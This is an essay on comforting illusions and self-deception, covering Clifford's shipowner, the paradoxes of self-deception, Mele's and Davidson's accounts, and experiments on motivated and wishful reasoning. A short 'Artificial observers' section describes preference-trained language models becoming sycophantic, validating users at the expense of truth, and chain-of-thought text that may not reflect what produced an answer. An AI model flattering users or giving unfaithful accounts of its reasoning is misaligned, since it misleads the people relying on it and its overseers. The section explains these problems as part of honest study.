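# Comforting illusions and self-deception: can an intelligent observer be immune?

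## The question and the argument against immunity

A comforting illusion is a false or unsupported belief that someone holds partly because it feels good or spares distress. Philosophers have mostly written about such beliefs as self-deception. Psychologists study them as products of motivated reasoning, or reasoning steered by a wish to reach a certain conclusion. Now that people take advice from AI systems, researchers also ask whether those systems encourage comforting illusions in their users or have something like them themselves. The question is whether a sufficiently intelligent observer, human or artificial, could be immune to such illusions.

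The classic example comes from the English mathematician W. K. Clifford, in *The Ethics of Belief* (1877). A shipowner is about to send out a ship full of emigrants. He knows that it is old, was not well built and has often needed repairs, and people have hinted that it may not be seaworthy. These doubts make him unhappy, and an overhaul would be expensive. So he reminds himself that the ship has come through many voyages and storms. He trusts Providence to look after the emigrant families, and he dismisses his suspicions of builders and contractors as ungenerous. By the day the ship sails, he has acquired a "sincere and comfortable conviction" that it is safe. It sinks in mid-ocean, and he collects the insurance.

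Clifford holds the owner guilty of the deaths. The owner's sincerity doesn't excuse him, because he had no right to believe the ship was safe on the evidence he had. Clifford then changes the ending so that the ship is sound and survives many more voyages, and he judges the owner just as guilty, though nobody finds him out. In this version the belief is true, but the owner still holds it for the same bad reasons, which is why the definition above covers unsupported beliefs as well as false ones. The word "partly" in the definition also matters, because the ship's record was real evidence, though much weaker than a look at the hull. An illusion mixed with some real evidence is harder to spot than a pure fantasy.

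### Error, ignorance, delusion and lies

Many false beliefs have nothing to do with comfort. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* (2006), Sam mishears the weather forecast and tells Joan that it will be sunny. Both are wrong, but neither will resist correction. Allison, in the same entry, believes against most of her evidence that her daughter has no learning difficulties, and explaining how she misreads the signs requires appealing to her hope or fear. She fits the entry's minimal description of self-deception, in which a motive or emotion leads someone to acquire and keep a false belief despite contrary evidence, and the person's behaviour may suggest some awareness of the truth. Philosophers dispute nearly everything beyond that, including whether a self-deceiver must know the truth to hide it from himself.

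Allison's trouble is not ignorance either. In *Self-Deception*, the philosopher Neil Van Leeuwen (2013) writes that a self-deceived belief comes "not just from stupidity or lack of information". He describes a businesswoman who has seen signs that her business will fail, but maintains that things are picking up and takes out a loan. More information cures ignorance, but she already has the information.

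Clinical delusion is harder to separate from self-deception. The American psychiatric manual DSM-5, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Delusion* (2009) quotes, defines a delusion as a false belief about external reality that a person firmly sustains despite obvious proof to the contrary and despite what almost everyone else believes. Delusions often bring misery. One patient in the entry insisted she had died two weeks earlier and anxiously asked whether the hospital was heaven. But some cases fall between delusion and ordinary self-deception. After a stroke had paralysed her left side, another woman said she could walk and clap her hands. Some theorists see this as an extreme form of self-deception, while others point to damage in the part of the brain that detects when a belief and reality disagree. The entry concludes that a clear-cut line between delusion and self-deception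 is very difficult to justify. Clifford's shipowner, at least, is clearly a case of ordinary self-deception, since none of his beliefs would seem bizarre to another shipowner.

He is not a liar either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) sets out the traditional definition, on which lying means making a statement to another person that you believe to be false, with the intention that they believe it. An owner who believes his ship is sound does not lie when he assures his passengers that it is. He also cannot lie to himself on this definition, because a lie has to be told to someone else.

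People can also deceive without lying. In one of the entry's examples, John asks Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend this week, and she answers that he has had mononucleosis for two weeks. Her answer is true, but she also went on a date with him the night before. A persuasive fiction is a false account that one mind gives another, shaped by purpose or training to be accepted. Its individual statements may all be true.

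### What immunity would require

Immunity to comforting illusions could mean never acquiring them, always detecting them, or always correcting them. A shipowner who never acquired them would keep worrying until somebody inspected the hull, and the price of repairs would not affect his estimate of the danger. An owner who always detected them might still persuade himself that the ship was safe, but he would notice at some point that he had done so because repairs were expensive. Detection does not guarantee correction, because people can see where a belief comes from and still hold it. A mother may say that she believes in her son's innocence because she is his mother, and go on believing it just as firmly.

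To detect a comforting illusion, an observer has to know why it holds a belief and whether it would have read the same evidence differently if the conclusion had been unwelcome. Noticing that the belief is pleasant is not enough, because a pleasant belief can be true, as in the case of the sound ship, and an observer that rejected every pleasant belief would lose many true ones. Clifford seems to have thought that anyone could have this self-knowledge. In a companion example, agitators on an island accuse members of a religious group of stealing children, and a commission finds the accused innocent. Clifford writes that any of the agitators would know he had no right to his belief if he chose to examine himself. He also says the shipowner worked himself into his conviction knowingly and willingly. If Clifford was right, detection takes honesty and some effort, but much of the case against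 immunity consists of reasons to doubt him.

Knowing that you are fallible in general is easier than knowing where you are wrong, but it doesn't help much. *The Paradox of the Preface* (Makinson, 1965) describes an author who believes every statement in his new book. Readers have found mistakes in his earlier books, so he also believes that at least one statement in this one is false. These beliefs cannot all be true together. Makinson tentatively concludes that each belief is rational but the whole collection is not. That would mean the author ought to change his beliefs, but knowing that the book contains a mistake doesn't help him decide which belief to change.

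The contradiction goes away if belief comes in degrees. Suppose the book contains 300 statements, the author is 99% confident of each, and 99% of the statements he holds with that confidence are true. He should then expect about three errors, and if the errors are independent, the chance that the book has none is about 5%. He can be nearly sure of every statement and also nearly sure that some statement is wrong, though he cannot say which. Such an author is well calibrated, which means that his confidence matches his accuracy, so 80% of the claims he holds at 80% confidence are true.

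Good calibration overall can even hide a bias toward comforting beliefs. Someone might make 100 claims at 80% confidence, half of them welcome to her and half unwelcome. If 35 of the welcome claims and 45 of the unwelcome ones prove true, she is perfectly calibrated overall, even though she was overconfident in the welcome claims (70% true) and underconfident in the unwelcome ones (90% true).

Bayes' rule is the standard account of how a degree of belief should change in response to evidence. The rule is P(H|E) = P(E|H) × P(H) / P(E). The new probability of a hypothesis is its old probability times the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by the overall probability of the evidence. A Bayesian reasoner is an idealised reasoner who always revises beliefs in this way. Suppose the shipowner puts the chance that his ship is unsound at 20%, and hires a surveyor who passes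 90% of sound ships and, by oversight, 10% of unsound ones. Among 1,000 ships like his, 200 are unsound, and 20 of those pass. The other 800 are sound, and 720 of those pass. If his ship passes, the chance that it is unsound falls to 20 in 740, a little under 3%. The owner's wishes can't change the arithmetic, but they can affect what goes into it, because he can start from too low a figure or decide that he doesn't need a survey.

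### Artificial observers

A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learns from a very large body of text to predict what comes next, and it writes by predicting one word, or piece of a word, at a time. Developers usually train it further by having people compare responses and mark the ones they prefer, then adjusting the model to produce more like those. If these people prefer responses that agree with them or praise their work, the training rewards agreement and praise along with accuracy. This can lead to sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or validate the user at the expense of truth, even if nobody intends it. An owner who asked such a system about his old ship, and let his hopes show, might get back a fluent version of the reasons he had already given himself.

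Many models also write out working steps in more or less ordinary language before they give an answer, like the rough work on an exam paper. Researchers call this a chain of thought, and it often helps with hard problems. But the model generates these steps as text, and they may not record what actually produced the answer. The shipowner also had a chain of reasoning, which covered the storms, Providence and the honesty of contractors but did not include the cost of the overhaul.

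### The argument

The argument against immunity has four premises:

1. The causes of a comforting belief are often hidden from the believer.
2. Intelligence does not remove those causes.
3. A mind that checks itself uses the very faculties that are in question.
4. Others can select the evidence they supply so as to please or persuade.

Therefore no observer can be certain from the inside that it is free of comforting illusions.

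The observation that causes can be hidden is old. Adam Smith wrote, in a passage quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics and Self-Deception*, that people often purposely turn away from facts that would make them think ill of themselves. The same article discusses the philosopher Herbert Fingarette, who gives a reason why people might not notice that they are turning away. Someone who refuses to spell out an awkward fact to himself must also avoid spelling out that he is avoiding it, or the policy would fail. Psychologists describe a more general pattern, the bias blind spot, in which people see bias in others more readily than in themselves. According to *Humans' Bias Blind Spot and Its Societal Significance*, it begins in childhood and appears across cultures.

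A cleverer shipowner might simply have had better arguments. The philosopher Alfred Mele has proposed a set of jointly sufficient conditions for self-deception. One of them, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists them, is that the belief results from "reflective, critical reasoning" which the person wrongly takes to be properly directed. Someone who meets that condition is already using the ability that was supposed to protect him, so reasoning can help a person believe what he wants to believe. Whether more reasoning helps or hurts on balance is an empirical question, and the premise about intelligence is the one that evidence could most easily weaken.

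Self-checking is logically limited because the judgment doing the checking may share the error it is looking for, just as looking at a slow clock again won't show that it is slow. There is also a psychological problem. Clifford considers a shipowner who is certain that his ship is sound but has her examined anyway, out of duty. He approves of this as far as it goes, but says that a man who holds a strong belief, or even wishes to hold it, cannot investigate as fairly as one who is really in doubt. Still, a wish need not distort every faculty equally. Someone who remembers last year's accounts too favorably can find the mistake with simple arithmetic, so a self-check can be useful even though it isn't independent.

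Evidence from other people would avoid this difficulty if one could always trust how they chose it. A surveyor who wants repeat business might pass every ship. His certificate should leave the owner's estimate of the risk at 20%, since he would have issued it whatever the ship's condition. An owner who mistakes him for the careful surveyor will lower the estimate to 3%, even though he applies Bayes' rule correctly. The surveyor can mislead him without writing anything false, by listing only the sound timbers.

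The conclusion is only that an observer cannot make certain, by looking inward, that it has no comforting illusions. Some observer may in fact have none. The much stronger claim that no one ever detects a comforting illusion is false. Even people with long-standing delusions sometimes recognize them as delusions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who stops believing, after many years, that he is a famous television broadcaster, and who may become depressed as a result. The stronger claim would require changing "often" to "always" in the premise about hidden causes and holding that every self-check fails, and ordinary experience counts against both.

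A critic could also object that the conclusion is trivial, because hardly anyone can be certain of anything from the inside. The objection has some force, since an argument that showed only that certainty is rare would not be worth much. But comforting illusions differ from random errors because they are biased in one direction. A random slip in reasoning is as likely to alarm as to console, and a second look will often catch it. A wish biases the second look in the same way as the original belief, so an observer who checks twice can end up more confident without being more accurate.

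## Self-deception: how one mind can be deceiver and deceived

A businesswoman who knows that her company is failing can tell an investor that it is doing well, and if he believes her, she has deceived him. This isn't puzzling, because they hold opposite beliefs about the company and only she knows that she is deceiving him. But the businesswoman in Van Leeuwen's example, who saw the signs of failure and took out a loan anyway, deceived herself. If self-deception works like ordinary deception, she has to hold both beliefs and be fooled by her own plan.

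### The two paradoxes

In *Real self-deception*, Mele (1997) argues that two common assumptions about deception each lead to a paradox when the deceiver and the victim are the same person. One is that a deceiver must know, or at least truly believe, that what he gets his victim to believe is false. The other is that deceiving is always intentional.

The assumption about knowledge leads to the static paradox, which concerns the self-deceiver's state of mind. As deceiver, the businesswoman believes that the company will not survive, but as victim she believes that it will. So she holds both beliefs, apparently at the same time, and it is hard to see how anyone could do that.

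It is a contradiction to say that a self-deceiver believes p and does not believe p, so nobody could be in that state. Baghramian and Nicholson point out in *The Puzzle of Self-Deception* that there is no contradiction in saying she believes p and also believes not-p, though it still sounds absurd. She might hold the two beliefs without combining them into the belief "p and not-p".

The dynamic paradox concerns the process of self-deception, and it comes from assuming that deception is intentional. If she deceives herself intentionally, she sets out to make herself believe something she knows is false. People generally know what they are intentionally doing, so she would know her own plan. The investor would not have believed her if he had known it, so she should see through the deception. But it is unclear how she could deceive herself without a plan.

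A few philosophers have concluded that nobody deceives himself. Mary Haight suggested that people who seem to do so are actually deceiving someone else. Most philosophers think examples of self-deception are too common to dismiss. Some try to separate the deceiver from the victim within one person, and others reject the assumptions that make self-deception seem impossible.

### Separating the deceiver from the victim

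One person can be both deceiver and deceived at different times. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an official who has done something illegal. She destroys the records and plants false diary entries and emails, knowing that she will probably forget having done so. When investigators question her a year later, she looks at the false evidence and sincerely concludes that she was not involved. She deceives herself intentionally, but she never believes both that she was involved and that she was not, because she has forgotten the plan by the time it works.

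This shows that a person can intentionally deceive herself, as Mele accepts. His own example is Ike, a forgetful prankster who falsely writes in his diary that he was brilliant in class and believes it weeks later. But Mele thinks such cases are very different from ordinary self-deception, and he seems to be right. An academic who reads a rejection letter and immediately decides that the referees misunderstood him has had no time to forget anything. José Luis Bermúdez replies that people can act intentionally without acting knowingly, because they can stop being aware of an intention while still carrying it out. That is plausible for a project that takes months, but less plausible for one that takes an afternoon.

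Donald Davidson divided the mind instead. He insisted that the self-deceiver must intend the deception, since someone who chooses to read a newspaper and believes a false report in it has not deceived himself. On his account, as Baghramian and Nicholson present it, the businesswoman's evidence leads her to believe that her company will probably fail. This painful belief motivates her to intentionally do something that will make her believe the opposite. The painful belief must remain, because it continues to motivate her. Davidson concluded that a boundary in her mind must separate the two beliefs. The boundary also keeps out the rule that one should believe whatever all the available evidence best supports, so she never applies that rule to the belief she wants to keep.

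Critics object that a part of the mind able to deceive the rest would have to be almost a person. It would need the goal of deceiving, a belief in the truth, a way of passing on false information and, Van Leeuwen adds, knowledge of what the rest of the mind already knows. Mark Johnston complained that Davidson turns the self-deceiver into a victim of something like multiple personality. The view also risks a regress, because parts enough like people to deceive one another are presumably enough like people to deceive themselves, and each would then need parts of its own.

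Davidson's defenders can reply that he only separated attitudes from each other and never claimed that the mind contains several agents. Everyone has some divisions of this kind. A man may know that it is Sunday and that his train doesn't run on Sundays, and still walk to the station. Some psychologists also report that people pursue goals flexibly without being aware of them, although philosophers disagree about whether that research applies to self-deception. But the man at the station notices his mistake as soon as he sees the empty platform, while the businesswoman can look at her accounts every week without noticing hers. Something has to keep her two beliefs apart each time she looks, and the more skilfully it does so, the more it resembles the inner agent that Davidson wanted to avoid.

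### Bias without a plan

Mele rejects both assumptions. In one ordinary sense, to deceive someone is just to cause him to believe something false. Mele once told his son that the boy's keys were on his desk, which he believed, and they weren't. He deceived his son in this sense without intending to and without disbelieving what he said. In self-deception, according to Mele, a desire does the work that a plan does in ordinary deception. He offers four conditions that are together sufficient for someone to enter self-deception in acquiring a belief that p:

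1. The belief that p is false.
2. The person treats evidence that bears on p, or seems to, in a way that a motive has biased.
3. This biased treatment causes the belief, and does so in a "nondeviant" way.
4. The evidence the person has at the time supports not-p better than p.

The word "nondeviant" rules out freak causes. If a man were so absorbed in his biased reasoning that he walked into a lamp-post, and the blow somehow gave him the belief, he would not have deceived himself. None of the conditions requires a self-deceived person to believe not-p or to intend deception, so neither paradox arises.

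A desire can distort how someone treats evidence in several ways. Don, the rejected academic in Mele's example, reads fair criticisms as misunderstandings. Sid, who is in love with his classmate Roz, takes her refusals to date him as a sign that she is playing hard to get, so he counts evidence against his belief as evidence for it. A historian who hopes that Plato shared her philosophical views searches the texts for support and consults commentaries she expects to agree with her. Some of this behaviour is intentional. Beth, a girl whose father has died, chooses to look at photographs of the two of them playing and turns away from memories of him leaving her behind to play ball with her brothers. She may end up believing, falsely, that he loved her best, although she intended only to look at the pictures that comforted her.

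One experiment that Mele cites suggests that this sort of bias is real. The psychologist Ziva Kunda gave 75 women and 86 men an article claiming that caffeine put women at risk of a breast disease. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine were less convinced of the connection than women who consumed little, while among men the heavy consumers were slightly more convinced. When the reported danger was modest, women who consumed a lot were no less convinced than other women. The threat therefore seems to have made the difference, since having drunk coffee for years and felt fine would have given them the same grounds for doubt in both cases. The results can be explained without supposing that the women first believed the article and then talked themselves out of it.

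Bermúdez and William Talbott object that people want many things to be true without coming to believe them. While revising his paper, Don may have wanted to believe that it was finished as much as he later wanted to believe that the referees were wrong, and his evidence may have been equally poor both times. Yet he kept working on the paper for another week. Talbott suggests that Don may have formed a hidden intention to deceive himself about the referees but not about the paper. Mele answers that something must then explain why he formed the intention only once, and whatever explains that may explain the bias directly. Submitting a bad paper would have done Don some harm, whereas wrongly blaming the referees afterwards would have done him very little.

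Mele's fuller answer draws on psychological research into how people test everyday hypotheses. People try to avoid the errors that would be worst for them, so they demand less evidence for some beliefs than for others. A simple decision rule illustrates this. Let q be the probability of p on the person's evidence, A the loss from believing p when it is false, and B the loss from believing not-p when p is true. The expected loss is (1 − q) × A from believing p and q × B from believing not-p. Believing p therefore has the lower expected loss whenever q is greater than A / (A + B).

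The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of Josh, who loves a particular chocolate and wants to believe that its makers do not exploit farmers. If he wrongly concludes that they do, he gives up his favourite pleasure for nothing. If that error feels nine times as bad to him as wrongly concluding that they do not, his threshold for believing that the chocolate is untainted is 1 / (1 + 9), or 10%. If he worked for a fair-trade organisation, he would lose his credibility by wrongly believing that his own chocolate was untainted. If that made this second error 27 times as bad as before, his threshold would rise to 27 / (27 + 9), or 75%, though he would like the chocolate as much as ever. Evidence that made it 30% likely that the chocolate was untainted would convince him in the first case but not in the second.

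The numbers are only illustrative, and Josh would not work them out, but they show his mistake, which is to base his belief on the costs. An ideal Bayesian reasoner could use the costs to decide whether to buy the chocolate, but would still put the probability at 30%.

Bermúdez objects that two people with the same evidence and the same stakes might still end up with different beliefs. Mele and others reply that too many things affect belief for anyone to expect a complete explanation of each case, and that intentionalists cannot say exactly when a hidden intention will form either. That reply seems fair, but it means we cannot tell whether someone has deceived himself just by knowing his wishes and evidence.

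### Jealousy, avowal and bad faith

A jealous husband who decides on scant evidence that his wife is unfaithful has come to believe what he fears. Philosophers call this twisted self-deception. It is hard to explain if self-deceivers intend to acquire beliefs they would like to be true, and a simple wishful bias does not explain it either. A better explanation is that one mistake would be worse for him than the other. If he would find it four times as bad to be fooled by an unfaithful wife as to accuse a faithful one, his threshold for believing in the affair is a probability of only 20%. Other explanations appeal to anxiety. Annette Barnes discusses someone who wrongly believes that he has left the stove on. The belief eventually reduces his anxiety because it makes him go back and check.

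Not everyone thinks costs are a sufficient explanation. Anna Elisabetta Galeotti argues that fear can make a person discount reassuring facts before he weighs any evidence. Whichever explanation is right, someone who habitually rechecked only her pleasant beliefs would not be immune, because she would miss false beliefs like the husband's, which emotion produced as surely as it produced Josh's.

Some people say one thing but act as if they believe another, which seems to support the view that the mind is divided. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes Ellen, who says she is doing well in biology but never looks at her test results, hurries away when her teacher tries to speak to her, and feels dread when she sees an email headed "your class performance". Robert Audi would say that she unconsciously knows the truth and sincerely says the opposite without believing it. Eric Funkhouser proposes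 that she believes she is failing but falsely believes that she believes she is doing well, so her mistake is about her own mind. On either view she never really has the comforting belief, so some critics deny that she is deceived at all.

Mele thinks that a suspicion would explain Ellen's behaviour. Someone who is 70% confident of passing still has a 30% chance of failure to worry about, enough to make an email from a teacher unpleasant. He later added to his sufficient conditions for self-deception that the person consciously believes there is a significant chance of being wrong. A suspicion explains dread and avoidance fairly well. It would explain Ellen's behaviour less well if she also turned down a place on next year's biology course and told her parents to expect bad news, because people do not usually prepare this way for an outcome they think unlikely. Even then, the line between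 a strong suspicion and a belief is not sharp.

In *Being and Nothingness* (1943), Jean-Paul Sartre described a form of self-deception he called bad faith. His example is a woman on a first date who knows roughly what her companion wants but does not want to decide about it yet. When he takes her hand, she leaves it in his, neither accepting nor refusing, and goes on talking about higher things as though the hand were not part of her. Sartre rejected the Freudian idea that a censor in the mind keeps the truth from her. A censor would have to recognise a truth in order to hold it back, and would then have to hide from itself what it was doing, so it would be both deceiver and deceived, which is the original problem.

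Sartre thought that a person in bad faith decides in advance not to ask for much evidence. This resembles Mele's low threshold, but Sartre thinks the person chooses the low standard, and, as the Stanford Encyclopedia notes, he sees self-deception as a failure to take responsibility for oneself. The woman may have no definite false belief and may only have avoided forming a true one. If so, she does not meet Mele's conditions, but he offers them only as sufficient, so he can allow that people deceive themselves in other ways.

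### Looking for contradictory beliefs in the laboratory

In *Self-Deception* (1979), Ruben Gur and Harold Sackeim tried to show experimentally that people hold contradictory beliefs. They set four criteria for self-deception: a person must hold two contradictory beliefs, the person must hold them at the same time, the person must be unaware of one of them, and a motive must explain that lack of awareness.

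Gur and Sackeim recorded participants' voices and played them back mixed with the voices of other people. After each sample, participants said whether the voice was their own. The experimenters also measured the galvanic skin response, a change in how well the skin conducts electricity when the sweat glands become active. According to *Self-Serving Bias and Self-Deception*, all the participants responded more strongly to their own voices. So when someone denied that a voice was hers but her skin reacted as it usually did to her own voice, Gur and Sackeim concluded that she both believed and disbelieved that it was hers. To test for a motive, they compared a success group with a failure group. The failure group more often failed to recognise their own voices, while the success group more often said that other people's voices were their own.

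The difference between the groups is some evidence of a motive. The case for two beliefs is weaker, because it depends on treating a skin response as a belief. Mele suggests that the body may react to a familiar sound more readily than the mind identifies it. A walker's heart may jump at a coiled hose without her believing, even unconsciously, that it is a snake. Douglas and Gibbins found similar results when people heard the voices of acquaintances. The skin response may therefore show only that a voice is familiar, and someone can find a voice familiar without believing that it is her own. *Voice recognition and self-deception* (1985), part of a later exchange with Sackeim and Gur, argued that their data could be explained without self-deception.

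Newer measurements have the same weakness. PsyPost's *Your body exhibits subtle physiological changes when you engage in self-deception* describes a study in which people sweated most when lying and least when telling the truth. People who were unsure how well they had performed were in between. The researchers saw this as an unconscious trace of deception, but uncertainty alone might make people sweat a little more.

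Quattrone and Tversky (1984), in *Causal versus diagnostic contingencies*, studied behavior rather than bodily reactions. They had 38 undergraduates hold a forearm in circulating cold water for as long as they could bear it, before and after exercise. According to the Stanford University News Service, the students thought the experiment was about how rapid changes in temperature affect heart rate after exercise. Between the two trials, some were told that a healthy heart is associated with greater tolerance of cold water after exercise, and others that it is associated with less. Although keeping an arm in cold water a little longer cannot improve the heart, the students tended to shift their tolerance in whichever direction meant good news, and most denied having tried to.

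Quattrone and Tversky concluded that many of these students believed they had not tried to shift their tolerance, but also believed, without being aware of it, that they had. Mele agrees that the students wanted a good result, acted to get one, and were sincere, and probably self-deceived, in denying it. But he argues that their desire for a healthy heart and their belief that a change in tolerance would be a sign of one are enough to explain what they did. They need not also have had a true belief about what they were doing. Mele compares them to a woman who goes to law school largely to win her parents' love but sincerely thinks she simply wants to be a lawyer, and whose behavior can be explained without supposing that she secretly knows better.

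Later work makes his interpretation more plausible. *Effort denial in self-deception* describes an experiment in which women changed their tolerance of pain when this would be a good sign for their future skin quality, though their ratings of their own effort implied the opposite. The paper's explanation is that a woman can put some weight on the idea that she chose to hold out longer and some on the idea that her body lasted longer, then shift the weight toward whichever suits her. She can do this because the feeling of pain leaves her unsure how much was up to her. *Self-deception requires vagueness* (Sloman, Fernbach and Hagmayer, 2010) proposes that this kind of self-deception depends on such leeway, and tests the idea in four experiments with a dot-tracking task. A person who shifts weight between two uncertain explanations never has to hold two full beliefs that contradict each other.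 Neither the voice experiments nor the cold-water experiments show that people hold such contradictory beliefs, though nobody has shown that they cannot.

### What there is to detect

The two accounts of self-deception give different reasons why the causes of a comforting belief might be hidden. If Davidson is right, the businesswoman still has her true belief about her company, and it sustains her false one. A friend might see signs of the true belief in what she avoids. It might also affect her body, since, as Mele remarks, an unconscious belief in the truth could produce some of the same telltale signs as a conscious one. She might even discover it herself, as people seem to when they say they knew all along, though they say this after learning the truth and may be mistaking an old suspicion for knowledge. To discover it while the deception lasts, she would have to get past the boundary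 that keeps it out of her reasoning.

If Mele is right, there may be no such belief to find. She could ask herself what she thinks about the company and answer, honestly, that it will recover. Any doubts she has are worth following up, but Mele's entry in the *Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy* (1998) allows that a self-deceived person can be fully confident. To detect the bias, she would have to read the accounts as if she did not care about the result. Don could not have done this on the day the letter came, but he managed something like it a few weeks later, when he reread the referees' comments in a more impartial frame of mind and saw that they were right.

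Neil Levy argues that people rarely know when such biases are operating, or on which of their beliefs. His critics reply that people often know their wishes could mislead them and can take extra care with the beliefs that matter most. These claims can both be true, just as Makinson's author could be sure his book contained a mistake without knowing where it was. Baghramian and Nicholson go further, saying that self-deception is by definition impossible to diagnose in oneself, though people can recognise it in hindsight. That may be too strong. Perring (1997) counts as self-deceived some people who avoid thinking about upsetting evidence and know well that they are putting their peace of mind ahead of the truth. Such a person could tell a friend what she was doing, although Richard Holton would call someone who freely admitted to it wilfully ignorant instead.

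Other people also have trouble identifying self-deception. *Real ascriptions of self-deception are fallible moral judgments* (1997), a commentary on Mele's article, argues that his conditions make it impossible in practice to say definitively that someone is self-deceived. To apply them, a friend would have to know what evidence the businesswoman had, how strongly it pointed toward failure, and whether a wish had affected how she read it or she was simply bad at reading accounts.

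The self-deception of the historian who hopes that Plato agreed with her may be the hardest to detect. Mele does not regard his fourth condition as necessary, and Mele (2012) still counts people as self-deceived if their evidence supports the false belief only because they gathered it selectively. If the historian has read only commentaries that favour her interpretation, she could review all her notes fairly and find nothing wrong. To find the mistake, she would have to read the commentaries she passed over, and her notes give her no reason to do so.

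## Comfort as a motive: what false beliefs pay

Mele's historian consults only the commentators she expects to agree with her about Plato. She might do this because she thinks they are the best scholars, or because she wants Plato to have been on her side, and her notes could look the same in either case. *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990) distinguishes these motives as an accuracy goal, which is to reach the correct conclusion, whatever it is, and a directional goal, which is to reach a particular conclusion.

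### How a wish becomes a belief

People usually reason better when they want to be accurate. In experiments that Kunda reviews, people who expected to justify their judgments to someone else relied less on first impressions and ethnic stereotypes. But when the psychologist Philip Tetlock waited until people had seen the evidence to tell them they would have to justify their judgments, it made no difference, even though they had not yet given any. Evidently, people can decide to be careful too late. Trying to be accurate can also make judgments worse if people use a bad method. In another of Tetlock's studies, people who expected to justify their predictions were more influenced by irrelevant information because they thought harder about it.

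Kunda argues that people with a directional goal try to build a case that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and adopt the belief only if they succeed. Their wish affects where they look for material. A student who wants to think she will do well may remember her good marks more readily than her bad ones, and invent a theory about why people with her personality succeed. She does not realise that she has searched only part of her memory, or that she might have made a good case for the opposite conclusion if she had wanted to believe it.

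Kunda and two colleagues tested directly for this biased search. They led some people to see introversion as an advantage and others to see extraversion as one. The people who valued introversion recalled more occasions when they had behaved like introverts, and recalled them faster. Their memories also limited how much they could change their view of themselves. Extraverts rated themselves as less extraverted when they thought introversion was an advantage, but still as much more extraverted than introverts rated themselves.

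People also demand stronger proof for conclusions they dislike. Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper gave supporters and opponents of capital punishment two studies, one finding that it deterred crime and one finding that it did not. Both groups made reasonable criticisms, such as small samples or missing controls, but mainly of the study they disagreed with. By the end the two groups were further apart than before. Yet after reading just one study, and before receiving a list of its possible faults, people on both sides moved toward its conclusion. Kunda infers that people accept unwelcome evidence if they cannot refute it.

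Kunda also suspected that wanting to be accurate might worsen a bias toward a preferred conclusion. Someone who would face serious consequences for being wrong might put more effort into defending the belief they wanted to hold. Nobody had seriously tested this when she wrote.

### Wishes or prior beliefs

For years psychologists disagreed about whether people needed a motive to draw flattering conclusions. In the 1970s critics argued that such conclusions might simply seem more plausible to people, given what they already believed. Smokers, for example, were less persuaded than nonsmokers by the US Surgeon General's report on the dangers of smoking. Suppose such a report is four times as likely to appear if smoking is dangerous as if it is harmless. A smoker who starts out 20% confident that smoking is dangerous should move to 50% after reading it, and a nonsmoker who starts at 60% should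 move to about 86%. They still disagree, but both applied Bayes' rule correctly and neither let a wish affect how he read the report.

The objection shows only that the smoker's reaction to the report cannot settle whether he is biased, since he may have arrived at his 20% through earlier wishful thinking. The same difficulty affects the experiment on capital punishment, whose two groups already held different beliefs, and it affects newer research. Tali Sharot and colleagues reported that people give too little weight to bad news about their future, but critics have argued that ordinary Bayesian updating could produce the same results.

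The caffeine study partly answers the objection, because men who drank a lot of coffee presumably had much the same beliefs about it as women who did. A better solution is to assign the motive at random. William Klein and Kunda showed people a man who answered a set of history questions perfectly, and told some of them that he would be their partner in a trivia game and others that he would be their opponent. His future partners, who had a reason to want him to be good, thought he was better at history than his future opponents did, though both groups had seen the same perfect score. The opponents also thought that luck mattered more in the game, and that the average student was better at it.

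### Wishful thinking under threat

Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues (2024), in *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking*, went further and gave the same person opposite motives at different times. In their first experiment, 60 people in Amsterdam had one wrist connected to a device that could give an electric shock, which they had set to a level they rated 7 to 9 out of 10 for pain. A striped patch appeared on a screen for 150 milliseconds, and they had to say whether it tilted left or right. They knew beforehand which tilt was dangerous. If that tilt appeared, they had a one-in-three chance of a shock during the next eight seconds, whatever they answered.

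Participants could not prevent a shock by their answers and earned a bonus for being right, so they had good reason to report the tilt as accurately as they could. But a person who believed she had seen the safe tilt would spend the eight seconds more comfortably. The experimenters kept changing which tilt was dangerous, so neither a habit of seeing left tilts nor differences in people's prior beliefs could produce the effect. They measured wishful thinking as people's accuracy on safe patterns minus their accuracy on threatening ones.

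Later experiments took place online and replaced the shock with the chance of losing money.

| Experiment | People | Task | Threat | Wishful thinking (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | Tilt of one patch | Electric shock | 4.1 |
| 2 | 221 | Tilt of one patch | Losing money | 16.5 |
| 3 | 426 | Overall tilt of eight patches | Losing money | 4.3 |
| 4 | 407 | Whether most of 100 dots were red or blue | Losing money | 8.5 |
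| 5, losses | 300 | Tilt of one patch | Losing money | About 14 |
| 5, gains | 300 | Tilt of one patch | Missing a gain | About −5 |

Across the first four experiments, people were right 78.1% of the time about safe patterns and 69.8% of the time about threatening ones. Guessing would have been right half the time, so the threat cut their advantage over guessing by almost a third.

The last two rows of the table may explain why earlier laboratory studies, which mostly offered people gains, had found so little wishful thinking. Both groups in the fifth experiment could expect to end up with the same amount of money, but one started with £16 and lost some, while the other started with nothing and won some. The people winning money were slightly pessimistic. They may have been hedging, because someone who says she did not see a winning pattern earns the accuracy bonus as a consolation if she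 is right. The pessimism was small and not statistically significant among people who said they liked taking risks.

Wishful thinking is the most plausible explanation for lower accuracy under threat, because two alternatives fit the results poorly. The 81% of people who understood that their answers did not control the losses showed about as much wishful thinking as the rest, so an imagined sense of control is unlikely to be the cause. If fear had made people clumsy, they should have done clearly better with no threat at all than they did on average with one. Without a threat, they did almost exactly as well in the dot experiment and only 2.7 points better in the second experiment. The evidence that anxiety in particular drives wishful thinking is weaker. More anxious people showed more of it, but the correlation was only marginally significant.

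People had more room to believe what they wanted when the evidence was unclear. In the shock experiment, wishful thinking was about 2.5 points for the easy and medium patterns and about 8 points for the hardest. People who said they always counted the dots showed very little wishful thinking and were right 88% of the time, compared with 73% for those who never counted. Only 36 people always counted, and because they chose to, they may have differed from the others in more than their method.

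Some people were also consistently more wishful than others. A person's wishful thinking in half of the trials correlated at about 0.5 with their wishful thinking in the other half. Most people leaned toward the comforting answer, but some leaned toward the frightening one, so they avoided this comforting illusion but were still biased.

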